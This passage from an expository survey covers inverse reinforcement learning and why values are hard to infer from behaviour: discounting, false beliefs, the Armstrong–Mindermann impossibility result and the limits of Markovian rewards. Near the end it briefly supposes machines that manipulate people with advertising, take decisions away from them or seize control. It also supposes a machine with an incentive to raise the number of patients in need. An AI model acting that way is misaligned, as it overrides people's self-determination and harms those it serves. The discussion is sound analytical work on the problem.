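Mixing up these two walkers would do little damage, since either would lose about 0.01 by taking the wrong route. The distance does not reflect this because it divides out the size of each reward. For an observer who cares about absolute losses, the theorem is less worrying than its wording suggests.

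The theorems about discount factors and transition probabilities also describe the worst case. A model counts as not robust if it allows even one pair of badly mismatched rewards, even if it would do well with most rewards. In the café example, mistaking 0.90 for 0.89 reverses the choice only if $z$ is below −70. If the observer knows that every step is worth between −10 and 10, the café route stays ahead by 0.6 to 0.8.

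Such limits protect less against larger errors. If the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.5, the lead is $0.7 + 0.4z$, and any $z$ below −1.75 reverses the choice. Errors of this size are plausible because, as Skalse and Abate note, published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

The theorems rule out a guarantee for methods that accept any reward, but they do not show how large the error usually is. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest that restricting the rewards could avoid some of the negative results. For instance, if only one transition in the environment earns any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. However, a restriction helps only if the expert's true reward satisfies it.

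### People who change their minds

Getting the discount factor right may not be enough, because people may not discount by a constant factor. Behavioural research suggests that their discounting is closer to hyperbolic, with a weight of $1/(1+kt)$ for a reward $t$ steps away. This weight shrinks by a smaller proportion with each further step, which can make people reverse their plans.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, while going home is worth 0. With $k = 1$, the whole plan looks worthwhile in advance:

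$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1$$

Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is immediate and its value is $-16 + 30/2 = -1$. Going home now looks better.

People with the same reward can act differently, depending on how they handle the conflict. A resolute person sticks to the original plan, buys the membership and exercises. A naive person buys it, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that they would go home and never buys it.

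An observer who assumes an optimal expert with an ordinary discount factor will misread two of these people. Because the naive person paid for a membership and didn't use it, the observer will infer that this person enjoys buying memberships, or at least that buying one costs nothing. The observer will also infer that the sophisticated person doesn't think fitness is worth the effort.

Choosing the right kind of discounting solves only part of the problem. Skalse and Abate study noisy versions of the three types in environments where every run eventually ends. They prove that even an observer who knows the expert's type and exact discount function usually cannot work out what the same person would do with a different discount function. In nearly all such environments, for every reward there is another reward that produces the same behaviour in the hyperbolic expert but has different optimal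 policies under ordinary discounting. The exception is when the two discount functions treat a delay of one step identically. A machine meant to pursue someone's goals without their procrastination therefore usually can't learn how to do so from that person's behaviour alone.

This theorem is about ambiguity under a correct model. A simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, shows how a wrong model can distort the inference. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last one. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1, and the observer wants to know how much she values having it done. One model assumes that she is optimal apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it gives a very high probability that she doesn't care about the task. When she finally does the work, the estimate of how much she cares ends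 only slightly above where it started, because under this model noise now explains the whole record. A second model, which allows for hyperbolic discounting, never gives a high probability that she doesn't care.

### When a false belief looks like a preference

An expert with an ordinary discount factor who chooses perfectly can still mislead the observer by being misinformed. Suppose the river road has reopened after improvements and now takes 15 minutes, but the commuter thinks it is still closed and takes the motorway, which averages 26. An observer who assumes the commuter knows about the reopening must infer a dislike of the river road worth at least 11 minutes a trip.

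Noisy choices don't separate beliefs from preferences either. Consider again the commuter who takes the river road on six mornings in ten, to whom, at a $\beta$ of 0.1, the motorway must seem about 4 minutes worse than the river road's usual 30. Let $b$ be the commuter's own estimate of the chance of a jam, and $L$ the lateness penalty in minutes. A clear run takes 20 minutes and a jam adds 30, so the record implies that

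$$20 + b\,(30 + L) \approx 34$$

If the commuter believes that jams occur on 20 per cent of days, which is the true rate, $L$ is about 40, as before. If the commuter believes the rate is 30 per cent, $L$ is about 17. At 47 per cent, $L$ is zero, meaning the commuter doesn't mind being late. The record is the same in every case. A machine with live traffic reports doesn't have to guess whether there is a jam, so it should act differently in each case.

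Economists usually rule out this problem by assuming rational expectations, that is, that people's beliefs about what will happen match the actual probabilities. The analyst can then estimate the probabilities from data and treat them as the expert's beliefs. Rawat and Rust call this a strong identifying assumption. Without it, the expert's beliefs are also unknown. In an environment with five states and two actions in each, a policy has five independent numbers, but beliefs about where each action leads can have 40.

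The assumption is most plausible when people make the same decision many times and see the results, as Harold Zurcher did with his bus engines. It is less plausible for decisions people make once or twice in a lifetime, such as choosing a pension. Even when decisions are frequent, people may never learn about options they avoid, just as the commuter who believes the river road is closed will not drive there to check.

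### Inferring beliefs from a known reward

An observer who already knows the reward can instead infer the expert's beliefs. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) studies whether professional players aim their serves to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. Rawat and Rust explain that it is reasonable here to set the reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. The state is the score, and the unknown is the server's beliefs about how each direction affects the chance of winning from that score. The analysts still had to restrict the form of those beliefs.

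According to game theory, a tennis server should vary the direction of the serve so that the receiver can't anticipate it. In equilibrium, every serve strategy the server might use gives the same chance of winning the game, because otherwise the server would switch to a better one. Anderson and colleagues tested this prediction on recorded matches and rejected it. They then computed the best serve strategy against each opponent's play and found that it would significantly raise most elite servers' chance of winning.

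These players have practised the decision for years, get feedback on every point and have a lot of money at stake, so rational expectations should hold here if they hold anywhere. An observer who assumed rational expectations would have to conclude that the servers lost games because they liked something better than winning, perhaps variety or serving at the body. False beliefs seem a more likely explanation.

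A separate analysis of ball-tracking data, however, found that male professionals' win rates were very consistent with equilibrium play. A best response also takes the receiver's habits as given, so some of the gain might disappear once receivers adapted. Finally, the reversed method assumes that the server's only goal is to win the current game, but a server may also want to save energy for the next set or hide a favourite serve for a tiebreak. The method would interpret this as a mistaken belief about how to win the game, just as ordinary IRL interprets a mistaken belief as a preference.

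### What the record leaves out

An observer can be wrong about more than a person's beliefs. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that turns out to be closed. An observer who assumes that the person knew it was closed will conclude that they wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug widely known not to work may believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

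The observer may also be wrong about what the expert was able to do. If the commuter's car cannot legally use the river road, an observer who doesn't know this will think the commuter keeps refusing a good route. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan showing that errors about the available options can be catastrophic for the inferred reward. It may not even be clear what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans ask whether a pilot's reflexive blow against an attacker tells us anything about the pilot's values. If software labeled the actions in a video, its labels would determine whether the blow counted as evidence before any inference began.

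Short records create a different problem, because they can leave out the purpose of what people do. A website's log may include a student reading course notes most evenings but not the exam or the job that follows. An observer with only the log could conclude that the student reads the notes for pleasure. Combining short records from many people doesn't fully solve this, since people who act differently on the same day may have different plans or be at different stages of the same one.

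Even a long record of behaviour can favour the wrong reward function. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but if it gets some details of the plan wrong, it may mispredict two days and score worse. An observer who selects the model with the best predictions will then conclude that the person enjoys the boring task, when they did it only to achieve the goal.

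Richer data might expose the error, since people who study for an exam read differently from people who read for fun. Steinhardt and Evans think this approach is reasonable but not certain to work. They suggest giving extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to the reward, here the prediction for day 100.

### Experiments on sensitivity to the human model

Measuring how large these errors are in practice requires experiments, which are hard to run with people because nobody knows their true rewards. Researchers can instead simulate an expert whose reward they wrote themselves, or study people whose goal seems obvious, as in tennis.

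Skalse reports that there has been little research on how sensitive IRL is to the behavioural model. In one exception, a 2021 empirical study, Chan and colleagues tried many models from behavioural psychology. They confirmed that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but also found that the errors can shrink as the model improves. The worst-case theorems do not guarantee this improvement, so the finding is some evidence that errors are typically less severe than in the worst case.

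In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also constructed small biases in the human model that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they proved that, under further assumptions, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model, and supported this with simulated and human data.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. They add that many of the results need a technical condition called strong log-concavity, and that Hong and colleagues do not establish whether it usually holds. Their third objection is that the paper compares rewards number by number, so two rewards can count as close while ranking every policy in opposite orders. These objections weaken the guarantee more than they weaken the experiments,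 which at least show that small errors in the human model need not ruin the inference.

A roughly correct human model may therefore be enough for an engineer who restricts the reward to a few sensible features and uses it only for similar tasks, but someone who lets the reward take any form can't count on this. There are also remedies besides better models of people. Viano and colleagues designed an IRL algorithm to cope with errors in the transition probabilities, and Skalse and Abate recommend combining demonstrations with other kinds of data and examining the learned reward before anyone relies on it.

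## Can an expert's values be told apart from the expert's mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that an expert's behaviour alone is not enough to learn both the reward and the right behavioural model, so a wrong behavioural model cannot be corrected from that data alone.

They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including every bias and limit of skill, so the person's policy is

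$$\pi = p(R)$$

Most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods assume a planner, the procedure that turns a reward into a policy, and solve for the reward. If the planner is also unknown, the observed policy can't determine the reward, because any reward fits when paired with a planner that ignores it and always outputs that policy.

More data do not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds even when the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Watching an optimal expert in several environments can rule out many rewards, but an unrestricted planner can reproduce any behaviour in the new environments too.

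### A chess player who keeps losing

Suppose someone plays at a chess club every week and nearly always loses. Most people would say that the player wants to win but isn't very good. Here are that explanation and four others, each of which predicts the same move in every position:

| Explanation | Reward | Planner | What a helpful machine would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Winning is good | Tries to win but overlooks threats | Point out the threats |
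| Indifferent | Zero for everything | Makes these moves whatever the reward is | Nothing in particular |
| Contented | 1 for each move the player in fact makes, 0 for any other | Picks the move with the highest immediate reward | Help the player make the same moves |
| Self-defeating | −1 for each move the player in fact makes, 0 for any other | Picks the move with the lowest immediate reward | Stop the player from making them |
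| Reversed | Losing is good | Makes the moves a weak player would make to win | Help the player lose |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, contented and self-defeating explanations degenerate. The contented player never makes a mistake, and loses the queen because that was the most enjoyable move available. The self-defeating player chooses the worst possible move every time. Neither description includes what a chess teacher would want to know, such as whether the player tends to overlook knights.

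The contented player's reward is closely related to the log-policy reward, which also explains any behaviour by rewarding the expert for it. The reversed explanation works because a planner that negates every reward produces the original behaviour when given a reward that has already been negated.

### How much a machine could lose

Suppose a machine takes over the player's games and can win or lose at will. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1 to someone who wants to win, and these values are reversed for someone who wants to lose. If the machine wins, it does perfectly for the first person and falls 2 short for the second. If it tosses a coin to decide, it falls 1 short on average for both. No strategy guarantees an average shortfall below 1 for both people, which is half the largest possible shortfall.

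The general version comes from Everitt and colleagues, who studied machines that receive corrupted rewards. The regret of a policy is the gap between its value and the best achievable value. Take any reward $R$ and its negative, and add up the machine's regret under each:

$$\big[V_R^{\max} - V_R^{\pi}\big] + \big[V_R^{\pi} - V_R^{\min}\big] = V_R^{\max} - V_R^{\min}$$

The machine's value $V_R^{\pi}$ cancels out when the two regrets are added, so one of them must be at least half of the sum. If $R$ is the reward with the widest gap in value between the best and worst policies, that regret is at least half of the worst regret any policy could have under any reward. Every reward fits the observed behaviour, so the observer cannot rule out this outcome.

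The bound concerns the worst case. Anyone who believes that most people at chess clubs want to win can do much better on average, but they can't get this belief from the moves.

### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

Other impossibility results in machine learning have the same form, and researchers usually get around them by giving simpler explanations a higher prior probability. That approach looks promising here, because "wants to win but overlooks threats" sounds much shorter than a reward function that lists the player's move in every position.

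Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Applying the planner to the reward in any explanation that fits gives the policy, so a program for the explanation needs only a short extra instruction to become a program for the policy. A program for the policy, in turn, needs only a few more symbols to become the contented explanation: "reward 1 for whatever this program outputs, and pick the move with the highest reward". Each degenerate explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest explanation that fits. Reversing an explanation likewise takes only two minus signs.

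This part is proved, but only under a condition on the programming language. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed length to any program, but that length can be huge. One could invent a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the weak-player explanation and every alternative takes a billion symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, meaning one that can express the conversions above in a few symbols. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, but which languages count as reasonable is an old open question. Counting running time as well as length doesn't favor the sensible explanation either, because the indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy itself.

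Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the remaining step but don't prove it. They conjecture that the explanation people would find sensible is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. This matters because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit. Suppose the shortest program for the player's policy is 1,000,000 bits long, and the contented explanation is 100 bits longer. If the weak-player explanation is 1,050,000 bits long, the prior all but excludes it. But if the weak-player explanation is itself the shortest program, the prior makes it $2^{100}$ times as probable as the contented one. So a proof that degenerate explanations are nearly as short as the shortest program doesn't show that a simplicity prior would select them.

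One of the three reasons Armstrong and Mindermann give for the conjecture is that human biases are full of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of someone's planner would have to include the sizes of such effects.

Judgements of rationality also depend on the judge. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So a particular division of behaviour into reward and mistakes seems to contain information about whoever made it, as well as about the behaviour. Finally, people have looked for a simple way to make this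 division for thousands of years without finding one.

### The comparison with physics

A similar argument applies to physics, but few people conclude from it that physicists should stop preferring simple theories. The history of the universe results from applying laws to initial conditions, and it too has degenerate explanations, such as an empty initial state together with a law that lists everything that happens afterward.

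The reasons for the conjecture also don't settle it, because the sensible explanation may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If people have aims and pursue them with flawed planning, the shortest program for the chess player's moves may contain the wish to win and the habit of overlooking threats as working parts. The contented explanation would then need the same parts plus a wrapper, so it would be longer. The failure to find a simple recipe is only weak evidence against this possibility, because nobody can search through all short programs.

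Even so, the comparison with physics is limited. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay that follows up the paper, points out that when two theories make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use to predict. The choice does matter for a machine that has to help the chess player, because the weak and reversed explanations predict the same moves but call for opposite kinds of help. Simplicity is also least useful for choosing between these two explanations, because "maximise a score that counts a win as 1" is no shorter than "minimise a score that counts a win as −1".

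The shortest program for a person's behaviour might not divide into a reward and a planner. If it had fifty interacting parts, someone would still have to decide which are values a machine should serve and which are mistakes it should correct.

### What the player says and thinks

The chess player might groan after a blunder and say "I threw that away". Most people would take this as good evidence that the player wanted to win. But speech is behaviour too, so it also fits the explanation that the player was content with the move and simply enjoys groaning and saying those words. To treat the remark as testimony, an observer has to assume that people usually know what they want and tell the truth about it. This assumption is reasonable and much weaker than perfect rationality, but no amount of recorded speech can establish it without a further assumption of the same kind.

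Knowing what the person was thinking could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one possible pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Her call is consistent with two rewards that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want the money and be going by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence to mean that he will.

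Knowing how Alice thinks would let an observer tell her values from her mistakes. A program for the first Alice computes her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. A program for the second estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. But this works only if the observer can tell which part of the program, or of a brain, represents the chance of winning.

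In economics, the usual model of preference shocks leaves little room for mistakes. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argue that choices can reveal mistakes as well as preferences if we assume something about what people could care about. Suppose someone would rather win $100 if a fair coin lands heads than $110 if it lands tails. If money is worth the same to them either way, they must wrongly believe that heads is more likely. But if they might enjoy money more after heads, the choice doesn't show a mistake. Most people would accept the assumption about money and coins, but equally safe assumptions about career or health choices are harder to find.

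### Inferring biases and preferences together

An observer can avoid the impossibility theorem by restricting which planners it considers. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) allowed for false beliefs, random noise, and both naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounting. They gave every combination of preferences, beliefs and biases a prior probability, then used Bayes' rule to infer all three together.

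In one example, a person walks through a small town with two identical doughnut shops and a vegetarian café. The person takes the shortest route to the café but goes into the second doughnut shop on the way. Someone who wanted a doughnut all along would have gone to the first shop, which was closer. The route therefore suggests that the person set out for the café and gave in to temptation, so the model infers a preference for the café unless the behaviour was very noisy. A sophisticated person with similar preferences takes a longer route to avoid passing the shop.

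Evans and colleagues then showed the model three trips by one person, who ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the longer route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A model that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise.

Evans and colleagues had no access to anyone's true preferences, so they used human judgement as the standard. They showed 50 people the same trips, and 54 per cent said the person preferred the café. This agrees with the model, but it is so close to an even split that it does little to show that either answer is correct. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for further work.

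The method produces an answer because all its planners pursue what the person wants, more or less competently, and none is self-defeating.

A biased person's preferences can even be easier to infer than a rational person's, if the observer knows about the bias. In an example from Chan and colleagues' *Human irrationality* (2021), two prizes lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away whichever prize is larger, so their behavior doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger prize, so an observer who knows that the person is an optimist learns which one they prefer.

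### Learning the planner from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to use a neural network to learn how experts plan in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). Their simulated experts moved around small grids looking for rewards. Some planned optimally, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to hyperbolic discounting, and each type also had a noisy version. The method assumed that an expert plans the same way on similar grids.

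That assumption is not enough, because a reversed planner can also be the same everywhere. Shah and colleagues therefore tried two additions. The first revealed the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations, so the network could learn how the expert plans before inferring the remaining rewards. The second started the network as an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. They scored each method by the share of the achievable reward a machine would earn by planning with the inferred rewards.

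| Method | Share of achievable reward, average over all experts |
|---|---|
| Assume an optimal expert | 67% |
| Assume a Boltzmann-rational expert | 80% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 90% |
| Learn both, starting from an optimal planner | 86% |
| Learn both, with no such starting point | 3% |

The last method is an experimental counterpart of the impossibility theorem. It also predicted behaviour best, getting 72 per cent of an optimal expert's moves right on new grids, while no other method exceeded 64 per cent. A method can therefore predict someone's behaviour more accurately than other methods while learning almost nothing about what that person wants.

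Shah and colleagues were cautious about the two successful methods because the neural network planned imprecisely. For an optimal expert, an exact planner earned 98 per cent of the achievable reward, compared with about 87 per cent for the learned planners. The researchers concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning biases. Their averages are more favourable to learning, since the exact planner earned only 72 per cent across all the experts and less than 10 per cent for some noisy ones.

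*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) dropped the planner and trained a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using examples where the reward was known. The network scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' grids. In a simulated robot task, the demonstrations were gestures in which the arm reached towards a target without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred reward closed 82 per cent of the distance to the target, compared with 90 per cent for one trained on the true reward. Robots trained with ordinary imitation methods ended up no closer to the target than they had started.

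Given enough labelled examples, the network can also learn the goal behind demonstrations that are consistently wrong, such as an arm that always reaches for the mirror image of its target. But the labels now have to supply the information that assumptions about the planner supplied before. With real people, someone would have to say what each person in the training data wanted, and the people the machine later serves would have to behave like those in the data.

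Another possible assumption is that mistakes fade with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still learning a task. If the observer knows only that the learner's average regret shrinks to zero, it can identify the learner's best action, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much better that action is than the others. The observer can find the best action simply by assigning all the reward to whatever the learner did last time. This is the contented explanation again, and it works because the assumption guarantees that the learner's habits become good.

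The observer can recover more if the learner is Boltzmann-rational with a known $\beta$ and gradually discovers the true rewards. The frequencies of past actions then reveal the sizes of the rewards up to a constant. Either assumption suits a beginner who improves every month. But if a chess player has lost for ten years without improving, an observer who made either assumption would mistake the player's persistent blunders for preferences.

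### Language models as a source of assumptions

People usually agree about what an ordinary person was trying to do. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. Language models learn from large amounts of text in which people explain one another's behaviour, so they may have absorbed many of these assumptions.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a language model to infer which restaurant someone prefers from their movements, when some restaurants may be closed. The language model proposes possible preferences and estimates how likely each action would be under each of them, and Bayes' rule combines the estimates. These estimates replace the planner, so researchers don't have to list the biases. However, the assumptions are harder to check because nobody has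 written them down.

Some evidence suggests that language models can misread people's values from their choices. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told two models about two currencies of equal value, the Tenit and the Tana, and said that people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Anyone who wants more money would make that choice, so it is not evidence of a preference for Tenits. Both models still favoured Tenits in their own choices, and all of GPT-4o's answers treated the human choices as showing a preference for Tenits.

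Yechiam and Tarabeih also gave the models abstracts of papers about loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. After reading one that reported a strong bias, GPT-4o weighed losses about 1.8 times as heavily as gains, compared with 1.1 times without the abstract. This result is less damaging than the one about currencies, because the researchers had told the model to use only the information provided. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

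Newer models also chose goals differently from people in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), which compared people with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People explored gradually and differed from one another, whereas most models either stuck to one solution or performed poorly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike. These differences are a reason not to substitute a model's own choices for a person's. They are weaker evidence against using a model to interpret people, since one can understand behaviour without sharing it.

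Researchers can also use language models as experts whose intended preferences they partly control. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) instructed models to give different weights to their own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. The models played three games about shared resources and common risks. Abels and colleagues used the models' choices to jointly infer the weights and habits such as short-sighted planning and repeating the last move.

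Inferring values and planning together predicted new choices better than assuming optimal planning did. Shah and colleagues' results show why good predictions are not enough, but here the inferred weights could also be checked against the instructions, and they broadly matched. Weights inferred from standard questionnaires and simple choice tests did not consistently predict what the models did in the games. If people are similar, asking them about one value at a time may not reliably show how they trade values off.

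### Who chooses the assumptions?

Telling an expert's values apart from the expert's mistakes requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. This is an assumption about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that can't be learned by observing the person. Examples are "people who groan after a blunder regret it" and "people who play chess usually want to win".

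At present, engineers mostly choose these assumptions, often without presenting them as claims about values. Evans and colleagues chose theirs by deciding which biases to allow. In supervised reward inference, the people who label the training data choose them. With a language model, the assumptions depend on the text it learned from and the company that trained it.

The choice of model matters most when people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model that allows for temptation can infer that this person would be better off quitting, while one that treats every purchase as a considered choice will recommend a cheaper brand of cigarettes. Letting the smoker decide seems fairest, though people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

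Assumptions about mistakes also determine how far a machine may overrule someone. If it assumes that people make no mistakes, it can show them manipulative advertisements and conclude from the resulting purchases that they wanted the products. Assuming that people make many mistakes gives it a reason to take decisions away from them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that a machine built only to maximize an irrational person's reward would take control, and that their framework doesn't yet capture self-determination.

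A machine can choose actions that do little harm if its assumptions are wrong. For example, it could offer the chess player an analysis of each lost game. A player who wants to win would benefit, and one who is happy with every move would lose only the few seconds it takes to decline.

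## Is a recovered reward a description of the expert's values?

If the behavioural model is right and the data leave only one reward for the situations in the record, an observer can predict what the expert will do in such situations but may still not know what the expert cares about.

The question is hard to answer partly because "reward" has several meanings. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that researchers use the word for how desirable something is in itself, how useful it is as a step towards something else, the goal of a task, and a biological signal that promotes learning. These can differ even for one person doing one job.

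Suppose IRL recovers a reward from recordings of a surgeon's hands, and the reward favours removing the whole tumour, limiting blood loss and finishing quickly. The operation requires these things, so a surgeon who wants to help the sick and one who wants to pay off a mortgage would make the same cuts. Their difference in motive doesn't matter for an instrument that steadies the surgeon's hand. It does matter for a program that manages the surgeon's diary, because the first surgeon would spend a free afternoon on patients who cannot pay and the second would spend it at a private clinic.

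Recording more of the surgeon's life, such as which jobs they take and how they spend their money and free afternoons, helps rule out wrong rewards, because the recovered reward must fit those choices as well as the ones made in surgery. But the same choice can have different motives. A surgeon who moves to a better-paid hospital may want the money for its own sake or may need it to pay for a parent's care.

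### Means that look like ends

The essay *Data for IRL* gives a simple example of a means that looks like an end. Someone walks to one corner of a room to fetch a key, then to another corner to open a chest. If the recorded states don't include whether the person is holding the key, the first walk seems to have no purpose. Maximum entropy IRL explained it by placing some reward along the way, and missed the connection between the key and the chest. Maximum causal entropy IRL did much better in this case, but according to the essay, it does not solve the general problem of missing features.

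Identifying the reward doesn't help here, because the observer can only identify a reward over the states they chose to record. A machine with the mistaken reward would keep visiting the first corner after somebody left the chest open.

Leaving the chest open is also the best way to test whether the person values the key itself. If they stop fetching it, it was only a means. We could likewise see whether the surgeon still works overtime after winning the lottery. The test works even when a means has turned into an end, as when someone takes up running to lose weight and keeps running after losing it. It is hard to apply to things that serve almost every purpose, such as money or good health, because few observers can arrange for someone to have no further use for them.

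### Commitments that nothing has tested

Suppose one bookkeeper would never falsify an account, and another would do it for £10,000. If nobody has ever offered either of them a bribe, their records are the same. This is the problem of states the expert never visits, and it matters especially for values because some of people's firmest commitments are rarely tested. Most parents, for example, never have to choose between their child and a large sum of money.

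An observer could offer the bookkeepers a fake bribe, but employers who did this routinely would probably lose their honest staff too. A gentler option is to use values learned from many people as a starting point for each new person, as *Data for IRL* suggests, since nearly everyone agrees, for example, that one shouldn't hurt others needlessly. This works well for values that almost everyone shares, but it does little to separate the two bookkeepers, because the observer would assume the same average for both on the point where they differ.

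### What one number per step cannot express

Besides the limits on what the observer can see, some values don't fit the format of a standard (Markovian) reward function, which gives a single number that depends only on the present state and action. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of wanting to keep a promise. Whether an action keeps a promise depends on what the person said earlier, so a Markovian reward can't express this wish unless the state includes the promise.

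Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove three results of this kind. The first is about people with several aims. Suppose a parent visits one of two grown-up children every weekend, and judges the year by the number of visits to whichever child got fewer. An even split scores 26, and visiting only one child scores 0. Now let a visit to the elder child have a reward of $a$ and a visit to the younger a reward of $b$. Without discounting, a year with $n$ visits to the elder earns

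$$an + b(52 - n)$$

This is a straight line in $n$, so the even split always scores halfway between the two extremes and can't beat both. The closest an observer can get is $a = b$, which makes every division equally good, so a machine with that reward might book all 52 visits with the same child.

Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward function can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several aims only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of those aims. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes strict priorities, such as putting safety first and using speed only to break ties. It also excludes thresholds, such as earning enough to live on and then maximizing free time.

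Their second result is about risk. Many people would take a guaranteed 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. For a single choice, an observer can represent this preference by giving the win a reward below 10. But willingness to gamble often depends on how much a person already has, so the reward for winning would have to change with the running total. Skalse and Abate prove that if two rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then their totals differ only by a scale factor and an added constant. The standard formulas for risk aversion are nonlinear functions of the total, so no Markovian reward can express them.

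The third result concerns rules about what an agent can still do. A hiker may insist on always being able to get back before dark. For any one mountain, an observer can express this rule by penalising places that are too far away to return from in time. If a bridge collapses, those penalties become wrong, although the hiker's rule hasn't changed. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can match such a rule in any given environment, but no single reward matches it in every environment unless the rule doesn't actually depend on what is possible.

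These limits apply to rankings of whole policies. Every policy with a fixed action in each state is the best policy under some reward, but Skalse and Abate consider this too weak a standard because machines often fail to find the best policy.

A stronger reply is that an observer can put more into the state. If the state includes running tallies of visits, a single reward at the end of the year, equal to the smaller tally, expresses the parent's aim exactly. So the format is less restrictive than it first seems. But the observer has to know in advance that the tallies matter, which is part of what they hoped to learn from the demonstrations.

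A bigger state doesn't help with values that a person can't weigh against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may think that neither option is better, but that they aren't equally good either. If they were equal, a small bonus such as a free flight should settle the choice, but for many people it wouldn't. Giving each option a single number can't represent this judgment, because either one number is higher or the two are equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using several numbers, or ranges, instead. They accept that a single number is reasonable for narrow decisions such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people know how to trade cost against quality or time against comfort. Our commuter's choice of road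 is a decision of this kind.

### Duty, habit and role

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen argued that people sometimes choose what they do not prefer. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), an essay that quotes the paper at length, describes his distinction between sympathy and commitment. Someone who feels sick on hearing about torture and acts to stop it shows sympathy, while someone who feels no worse but thinks it is wrong and is ready to act shows commitment.

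Suppose two people each give £50 a month to a campaign against torture, one from sympathy and one from commitment. Their bank records are identical. A machine built to make them feel better could hide all news of torture from them. That would relieve the first donor's distress but do nothing for the second, whose concern was not about their own feelings.

Sen concluded that observing choices alone can't provide the evidence for commitment, and that we also need introspection and discussion. This seems right for an observer who only watches. An experiment could provide some of the evidence, for instance by offering the donors a way to stop hearing about the subject, though a committed donor might also accept the offer just to have some quiet.

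A defender of the single reward can include duties in it, since they influence what people do. This works for prediction, but the same duty can be written in more than one way. Suppose a nurse stays late whenever a patient needs help. A reward of 5 for staying with a patient in need and a penalty of 5 for leaving one predict the same behavior, because the nurse has no control over who falls ill. The penalty is closer to how most people think of a duty. A machine that could affect how many patients need help would have an incentive to increase that number under the reward and reduce it under the penalty.

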